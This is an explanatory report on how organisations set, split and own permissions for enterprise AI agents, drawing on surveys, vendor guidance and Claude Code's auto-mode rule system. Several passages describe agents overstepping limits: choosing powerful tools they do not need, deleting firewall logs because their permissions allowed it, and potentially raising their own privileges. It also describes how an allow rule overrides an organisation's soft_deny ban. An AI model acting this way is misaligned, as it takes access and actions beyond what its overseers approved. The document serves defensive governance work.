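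Raghu Nandakumara, vice president of industry strategy at the security company Illumio, says nobody can list in advance everything a persistent agent might try. He calls the attempt "a losing battle" and wants strict limits on what agents can reach (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Randolph Barr, Cequence's CISO, thinks companies mistake written policy for control. He told SecureWorld that following a process makes a company secure only "if the person creating the agent gets it right".

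Deployers' best argument is that an agent is useful largely because it can work alone. Simon Willison, the programmer who warned about the lethal trifecta, said in his 2025 talk *Living dangerously with Claude* that Claude Code felt like a different product with its permission prompts turned off, because he could leave it to solve difficult problems while he did something else. He was objecting to interruptions more than to limits, since he recommended a sandbox for this kind of work.

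Deployers can also argue that nobody knows what access a new agent needs until it has done some work. Nandakumara concedes this, although his company sells restrictions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Organisations therefore plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, but in his experience they rarely do.

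Many security leaders accept the deployers' concern. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes their aim fairly well in its title. A CISO who makes an agent useless wastes the organisation's money, and employees may replace the agent with something less visible.

### Access first and limits later

If organisations grant access now and plan to restrict it later, deployers get their preferred limits by default. The largest relevant survey, Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, is consistent with this. Zorz reports that 70% now let AI act where a person would have had to approve the decision a year earlier, and that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. According to Lagonsin, 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than 12 months before.

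Most of the respondents (69%) agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when Illumio asked for their two main controls, only 25% chose explicitly defining what an agent may do. That option came last, behind others such as human oversight and instructions built into the AI itself.

This result doesn't necessarily mean that companies neglect access limits. Respondents could name only two controls, so a company might carefully define its agents' permissions and still rank two others higher. Illumio sells products that divide a network into sections to contain a breach, so it gains if buyers believe that companies have neglected access limits. The sample also mixed IT and security staff, so the results can't show whether the two groups disagreed.

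EMA asked more directly how organisations provision their agents. Only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access scoped to the task. Another 38.1% gave broad standing access with periodic reviews, and 7.9% gave broad access that they rarely or never reviewed. Nearly 11% gave each agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

Yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* headlines this contrast, which supports the case for Cequence's products. Some of the confidence may be justified, since broad access could be close to what an agent needs if the company reviews it often. But confidence this widespread is hard to reconcile with about a fifth of organisations copying the deployer's permissions or having no consistent process.

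### The compliance budget

Strict limits protect an organisation only if people keep working within them. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008), asking why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits to themselves and to the company.

The three researchers concluded that people have a limited willingness to comply, which they compared to a financial budget. Each rule that takes time or gets in the way of work uses up some of it. Once it runs out, employees start to ignore or work around rules, even if they would have accepted any one of them on its own. Managers should therefore use it for the rules that matter most.

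For agents, the idea gives security teams their own reason to care about blocked tasks. Suppose an employee gives an agent 20 tasks a day and spends 10 minutes on each one the system blocks. RoBERTa's strictest setting blocks 27% of tasks, so the employee would spend 54 minutes a day on them. Haiku's 0.7/0.5/0.3 setting blocks 11%, which would take 22 minutes. An employee who will tolerate half an hour of interruptions a day would accept Haiku's setting but look for a way around RoBERTa's.

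The workaround may be an old credential with every permission in the employee's role. In Noyan's test, such a credential would have carried over-grants with a weight of roughly 17.5 on an average task. If v is the share of blocked tasks that employees complete with it, the average excess is approximately

strict setting: 0.42 + 4.6v

looser setting: 1.12 + 1.8v

The strict setting leaves less excess if employees respect every refusal. The two settings are equal when v is about 25%, and the looser one is safer above that. If employees used the old credential for half of all blocked tasks, the average excess would be about 2.7 under the strict setting and 2.0 under the looser one. The calculation assumes that employees are equally likely to work around a refusal under both settings. If a strict setting tires them sooner, as the compliance budget implies, it would lose its advantage at a lower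 v.

These figures show how workarounds could reverse a ranking, but not how often people use them. Seventeen interviews can reveal people's reasons but not the size of anyone's budget, and the employees were following rules themselves, not supervising software. A company can also block the workaround by revoking old credentials, if it can find them.

### Agents without approval

Several surveys suggest that many companies cannot find all their AI agents. In EMA's survey, 47% of organisations could not reliably list every agent they had deployed. In Illumio's, 26% of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, based on a survey of executives and knowledge workers, also describes widespread use of unapproved AI tools. Okta sells software for managing identities, including those of agents.

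Personal accounts make the problem harder to see. In a survey covered by CIO Influence, 88% of organisations could not reliably distinguish a company AI account from a personal one on the same platform. A security team might approve a service for company use but be unable to tell when an employee is giving company data to a personal account.

None of these figures directly measures how many agents employees use to escape restrictions. An approved agent may be missing from a list because of poor records. An unapproved connection could come from an employee's decision or from an agent that found a route nobody had considered.

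Other explanations are also plausible. Molly McLain Sterling, a cybersecurity strategist at Proofpoint, describes the "YOLO developer", an engineer who gives agents "dangerous levels of permissions" without considering the security implications. Such a person isn't making the trade-off that the compliance budget describes. Zeltser points out that employees outside engineering now generate code with AI, often outside the process where the company's security tools check it. Many may never have encountered that process, so relaxing its limits would not bring them into it.

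The evidence that unapproved agents are common is therefore stronger than the evidence that strict permissions cause them. A company could test for a causal link by tightening or loosening its limits in some departments and counting unapproved connections before and after.

### How much finer permissions could remove

Some of the conflict may come from setting a single limit for a whole department, like the engineering limit in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. If the two sides can negotiate only that limit, the deployer will point to the access that debugging needs, and the security team will point to the harm an agent summarising a README could do with the same access. If each task had its own limit, they might agree on the limits for both tasks.

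Noyan's results allow a rough estimate of how far this could go. At RoBERTa's 0.8/0.6/0.4 setting, permissions to read the database and send external email together account for 51% of the excess weight. Suppose that splitting these two permissions more finely removed all their over-grants. The excess would fall from 0.53 to about 0.26. Suppose also that under-grants fell from 21% to 18%, as they did when Noyan tried a fixed list of approved cases for external email. The costs would then be:

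- With a = 1: 0.18 + 0.26 = 0.44
- With a = 10: 1.80 + 0.26 = 2.06

Both costs are lower than the parties' best costs in the original comparison, so both parties would prefer this version to any setting they have now. But the security team's cost would fall by 36% from its previous best, and the deployer's by only 7%. Finer permissions would remove about half of the excess weight but only one in seven of the blocked tasks, because under-grants are not concentrated in a few permissions.

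This estimate is optimistic because finer permissions could also increase under-grants, and someone would have to define and maintain them. Haiku might also improve with finer permissions, and the two parties could then disagree about which improved classifier to use.

Limits taken from the user's own words might reduce over-grants while burdening deployers less. *RATION* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts limits stated explicitly in the user's request. The system can restrict an argument to certain values or cap the amount per call, the number of calls, or the total amount across calls. If a user asks an agent to pay three invoices of no more than $500 each, the system could limit the agent to three payments of up to $500 each.

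Under its instructions, the model may not add restrictions that the request does not state or turn a minimum requirement into a maximum. The resulting limits come from the request itself, so a deployer has little reason to object to them. But they add no protection when the user only asks the agent to pay the invoices, because that request states no restrictions.

Finer permissions help least when the useful action is also the dangerous one. An agent that repairs a live system has to be able to change it, and an organisation can restrict the agent to that system without knowing whether the repair will work. In Illumio's survey, only 29% of respondents were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access. Even if the permission to deploy code were split into smaller ones, the other 71% still would not know whether the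 agent's code was safe.

Deployers and security teams can find out how much they disagree before they enforce any limits. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode, which records the permissions it would have refused but lets the agent keep working. From a few weeks of these records, a company could see which of its tasks a strict setting would block. Because the agent would keep its broad access during the trial, a security team might reasonably insist on starting with agents that can't reach customer data or live systems.

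## Who decides which limits

An observe-only trial can show a company which tasks a strict setting would block, but somebody still has to choose the setting. The choice is easier to assign if the company splits it into four decisions:

- What no agent may ever do, such as deleting backups.
- What one particular agent may do across all its tasks.
- What the current task needs.
- Whether to allow an exception when a limit blocks useful work.

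Under a common proposal, the security team writes the bans that cover every agent, and each agent's business owner sets that agent's outer limit. Software narrows that limit for each task, and a named person approves exceptions. In a similar budget scheme from Parkinson and colleagues, the security team sets a ceiling, and the owner sets an envelope and handles exceptions.

The division makes sense because an owner knows what the agent's job requires, but a leak may mostly harm other departments, so the security team keeps control of the bans. Neither the owner nor the security team can review every task, so the company in the earlier example, with 20 agents and 250,000 tasks a year, needs software to do it.

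It is harder to decide who should approve exceptions. The 27,500 blocked tasks a year in that example come to 110 each working day. A central security team would struggle to judge that many requests, but 20 owners would have only five or six each a day. But owners would then be approving requests from their own agents, whose work they want done.

### Disagreements over the middle limit

Proposals differ most over who should set the outer limit for a single agent. Parkinson and colleagues give this job to the owner. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from a Singapore government agency, suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses, including limits on data access, and that cybersecurity teams then supply baseline guardrails for the technical teams to adapt. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the CISO should own what an agent can access and is allowed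 to do.

If the CISO sets the outer limit on an agent's permissions, the business owner has to answer for an agent whose limit somebody else chose. Letting the owner set it gives the decision to the person who gains most from wide permissions. One compromise is to let owners set limits on their own data and systems, and require the security team's agreement when an agent can reach anyone else's.

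A second gap concerns exceptions to the bans. Parkinson and colleagues treat forbidden combinations as absolute, yet they also suggest letting the owner approve an exception for copying private code into a public repository. The owner could then lift a ban that the security team wrote. Sending such requests to whoever set the ban would be more consistent.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cybersecurity agencies wrote, advises against letting the agent make any of these decisions. It recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges and having designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval. Claude Code's auto mode is a borderline case, because a separate model uses rules that people wrote to decide which actions go ahead. The agencies also recommend using a second agent to check new tasks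 against policy, so they seem to accept some automated judgement.

### Limits for the service, the transaction and the user

Several people's decisions can apply to the same action if the software enforces them separately. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes how to do this in Amazon's cloud. Each agent runs under a role, called the service identity, that sets broad limits on what it can do. Each transaction gets a credential that lasts 15 to 60 minutes and has a narrower policy for the task. If the agent acts for a user, the resource also checks that user's rights. Organisation-wide rules apply to every agent account.

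Roughly, the agent can use only the permissions in

O ∩ S ∩ T ∩ U

where O is what the organisation allows, S what the service role allows, T what the transaction's credential allows and U what the user may do.

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to list one customer's unpaid invoices. The service role can read every customer's records, but the temporary credential covers only this customer. The clerk isn't cleared to see bank details, so the agent can't retrieve them either.

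The user's limit matters because an agent often has more rights than the person directing it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this. Checking the user's rights would have prevented the deletion. IMDA proposes as a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

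AWS also recommends setting a maximum on the service role's permissions that holds even if someone later widens the role's policies. A security team can then control the maximum and let the deployer adjust the role beneath it. AWS warns that without a maximum, an agent that can edit policies may be able to raise its own privileges. AWS assigns limits to technical layers but leaves each organisation to decide who sets them.

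### What a Claude Code administrator can fix

In Claude Code, administrators can apply managed settings across an organisation. The `defaultMode` setting determines the mode in which sessions start, and `disableAutoMode` turns auto mode off. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Each copy of Claude Code picks up changes when it next starts or at an hourly check.

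Administrators can also write rules of different strengths. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the main ones:

| Rule | Effect on a matching action | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| `permissions.deny` | The software blocks it before the classifier runs | Neither the classifier nor the user's instructions |
| `hard_deny` | The classifier blocks it | Nothing in auto mode, though the user can switch modes or run the command by hand |
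| `soft_deny` | The classifier blocks it | A user who asks for that exact action, or an `allow` rule |
| `permissions.ask` | The software asks a person | The person's answer |

The two strongest rules fail in different ways. Software matches a `permissions.deny` rule against the tool and command, so the result is predictable, but the rule covers only the commands its author thought of. A `hard_deny` rule is written in ordinary language and might, for example, ban sending code to outside review services. It can cover actions nobody listed, but only if the classifier recognises them.

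Developers can add their own rules and cannot remove the organisation's. However, an `allow` rule makes an exception to `soft_deny`, so a developer can use one to override the organisation's `soft_deny` rule. For example, if an administrator uses `soft_deny` to stop agents from editing live infrastructure files, a developer can add an `allow` rule that permits those edits. An administrator who wants a ban that developers cannot override has to use one of the stronger rules.

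The classifier ignores `autoMode` rules stored in a project's folder, so someone who can change a shared repository can't loosen the rules for everyone who opens it. But administrators can accidentally weaken protection if they write their own list and leave out the marker that keeps the built-in rules, because their list then replaces the built-in one. For `hard_deny`, this removes the standard ban on leaking data.

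When an organisation doesn't set its own limits, the vendor's default applies, and it can be very permissive. Microsoft says its identity service, Entra, grants every request an agent makes for an access token unless an administrator has set a policy to block it.

### Changing the limits over time

Logging decisions before enforcing them lets a company find bad rules without disrupting work. In observe-only mode, the upload rule that blocked 28 Data and Analytics tasks in Noyan's test would have produced 28 log entries and let the tasks continue. Noyan therefore prefers the stricter RoBERTa classifier for observe-only use, where its many under-grants don't block any tasks.

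Logs can also help to write the limits. AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from the permissions an agent has used, and recommends a quarterly review to remove unused ones. This takes little work, but an agent may use permissions it doesn't need. In the ToolPrivBench tests described earlier, many agents chose powerful tools when ordinary ones would have worked. A policy drafted from those agents' logs would include the unnecessary permissions.

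The opposite mistake is to remove a permission the agent needs only rarely. An agent that helps close the company's accounts once a year might not use its access to the ledger for three quarters in a row. If a reviewer removes the access completely, the agent will fail when the accounts are due. In the scheme from Parkinson and colleagues, the owner can take a permission out of the baseline and leave it in the envelope, so the agent can still lease it.

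In the scheme Parkinson and colleagues propose, software would suggest adding a permission to an agent's baseline if the agent has leased it in at least a share θ of its last n tasks, and removing a baseline permission if the agent hasn't used it during the review period. The owner would decide in both cases. A separate rule can forbid an agent from permanently holding a permission that is acceptable for a few minutes. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this process or found good values for θ and n.

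A new agent has no history to review. *Reimagine 2026*, an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives, recommends starting with human approval and widening the agent's autonomy once it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire". Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, adds that the company should keep the option to narrow that autonomy again.

### A request for permanent write access

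The GitHub assistant can show how such a review might work. Suppose its baseline lets it read public issues, and it has leased write access to one public repository in eight of its last ten tasks. The owner has set θ to 80% and n to 10, so the software proposes making the write access permanent. The review could then go as follows:

1. The software lists the eight tasks, the permission and the length of each lease. Parkinson and colleagues want the explanations that owners see to come from the issuer's own records, because a prompt injection could shape the agent's account.
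2. The owner confirms that all eight tasks were build fixes and really did need write access. The other two were summaries of issues.
3. The owner compares the exposure. Each task lasted 20 minutes, and the agent held write access for six minutes of each build fix. With a weight of 3 for writing, the leases gave a total exposure of 3 × 6 × 8 = 144. Permanent access would have given 3 × 20 × 10 = 600, about four times as much.
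4. The software checks the proposed baseline against the security team's bans. Reading public issues brings in untrusted input, and writing to a public repository is a way to send data out. The Rule of Two allows this pair, so the proposal passes.
5. The owner looks at what the new baseline would prevent. Every session would now start with two of the three dangerous properties, so the issuer would refuse any request to read private code, even in a session that never wrote anything.

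The owner has good reason to refuse, even though the agent uses the permission often and the proposal breaks no rule. The simplest alternative is to keep the leases and approve them automatically for build fixes. The owner could also create a second agent for build fixes, with write access to that repository and no access to public issues. Microsoft similarly recommends separate roles for reading and writing when a workflow involves both investigating and repairing.

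If the developer wanted one agent to read issues filed by outsiders, read private code and publish changes in the same session, the request would break a ban and go to the security team, which might approve a single use after seeing the exact change.

### How reasonable additions accumulate

Microsoft's guidance from July 2026 describes how an agent's permissions can grow without anyone intending it. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first job only involves looking things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader permissions than the new job needs.

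Even a strict test for each addition allows some growth. If a share p of tasks use a permission, it is an over-grant in the remaining 1 − p. Several permanent additions therefore create an average of

Σ (1 − pᵢ)

over-grants per task. Six permissions that 80% of tasks use would add 1.2 over-grants to the average task. If half of the tasks used each one, the six would add 3.

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with four permissions has 6 possible pairs and 4 possible groups of three, while an agent with ten has 45 and 120. Most of these groups are harmless, but someone who reviews requests for the six additional permissions one at a time may never consider the 116 new groups of three. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse an agent's permissions together, because several reasonable roles can combine to allow a harmful series of actions.

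The Australian Signals Directorate describes how this could go wrong. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

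Widening an agent's access whenever it reports an access error is a common shortcut that makes the growth worse. AWS warns against it unless someone has first checked that the agent should be doing what it tried to do. Another common shortcut is granting temporary access with no expiry date, which in practice becomes permanent. Microsoft also wants owners to reapprove an agent's access whenever its workflow changes materially. Scheduled reviews alone could leave a repurposed agent with the wrong permissions for months.

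### Who answers for the outcome

Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, and the CISO should own the guardrails, including how quickly someone can stop the agent. He considers it a mistake to make security own business decisions, which happens when a company names nobody else. He would keep an agent out of live use until it has a named owner.

One objection is that people will blame security anyway. Investigators can easily find an access setting that might have prevented an incident, and under this division the settings belong to the CISO. Amazon, for example, blamed misconfigured access controls for its December 2025 outage. A business leader who pressed for wide access could do the same, and many CISOs already worry about their own liability.

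The incident test described earlier helps separate the two responsibilities. If the agent would have caused the same damage without any over-grants, the main question is whether the company should have used an agent for that work, which is the business leader's decision. If an over-grant made the damage possible, responsibility depends on who asked for the permission, who approved it and whether anyone objected. A company can only establish this if it recorded those details when it granted the access.

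Some cases will still be unclear. SaaStr, for example, didn't know about Replit's shared database, so nobody there knowingly gave the agent access to live data. Nandakumara says the vendor is "never the answer" and the organisation that switched the agent on owns what it does. But a customer can't restrict access it doesn't know about. IMDA advises organisations to settle security obligations in their contracts with vendors and to narrow an agent's use if the vendor's controls are inadequate.

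PwC Singapore uses a more detailed division of responsibility for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, and a technology risk team advises on access rights and other controls. Developers build and monitor the guardrails, and users check and approve the drafts. The work is fairly low-risk, so the arrangement hasn't been tested in the hardest case, where an agent does serious damage and everyone involved can point to someone else's approval.

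### Binding duties and official advice

Financial firms may have less freedom to leave the owner unnamed. Nandakumara told Zorz that the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. He cited no specific rule in his published comments. The UK regime binds the firms it covers, but it predates AI agents and applies to senior managers' responsibilities in general. Naming an accountable executive wouldn't settle whether that person or the CISO should choose an agent's permissions.

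The joint guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is advisory. The agencies ask organisations to write legal accountability and risk ownership into their policies, limit agents to the minimum privileges for each task, and require human approval for high-impact actions. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already go well beyond this, including those that let agents change live systems. The agencies explicitly put containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, so their advice is closer to the security team's position than the deployer's.

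Singapore's framework is also voluntary. IMDA published the current version in May 2026, updated it in June, and calls it a living document. IMDA is more sympathetic to deployers and accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It asks organisations to choose the checkpoints where approval matters and to check whether the approvers are paying attention. A reviewer who answers very quickly or almost never rejects a request may be approving by habit, but the requests may also be safe.

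NIST has not yet set any requirements in its project on agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session about the project. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions, and it is still accepting feedback.

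OWASP, an online community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Microsoft notes that OWASP's Top 10 lists have become a common baseline for security programmes, so a company might adopt this one as an internal standard or write it into a contract. OWASP cannot compel anyone to follow it. The joint guidance refers organisations to OWASP's work when they assess threats to an agent.

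### Evidence on incidents and delays

There is little evidence on whether any division of these decisions works better than another. The best-documented example in Singapore's framework is Dayos, a company that sells automation software and replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%.

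Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It doesn't compare incidents or waiting times before and after the change. Its categories also show that an action's label can determine whether the agent may take it. Dayos lets the agent handle "access requests" automatically because it considers them fully reversible, but doesn't let it make "permission modifications". Granting an access request can change someone's permissions, and withdrawing the access later doesn't erase what that person has read.

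The evidence on delay is also indirect. Some organisations in AWS's interviews still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. According to Markovic, some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS sells the services on which many of these experiments would run, and the interviews don't show how often teams stop asking. But they suggest that matching the length of a review to the risk could help security teams as well as deployers.

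The drug company MSD has tried to do this for its 75,000 employees. It sorts agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the higher levels may need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. By default, MSD also confines agents built into vendors' products to those products. Its account doesn't include review times or the number of incidents prevented.

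A company could measure delays fairly quickly by recording how long each request waits and how many tasks fail for lack of a permission. Serious incidents are much harder to study. Suppose the company with 250,000 tasks a year expects one serious incident annually, and a new arrangement halves that rate. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a year without one rises from about 37% to 61%, so a single year without an incident would be weak evidence that the new arrangement had worked. Many companies would have to pool their records, using the same definition of an incident, to measure the effect.
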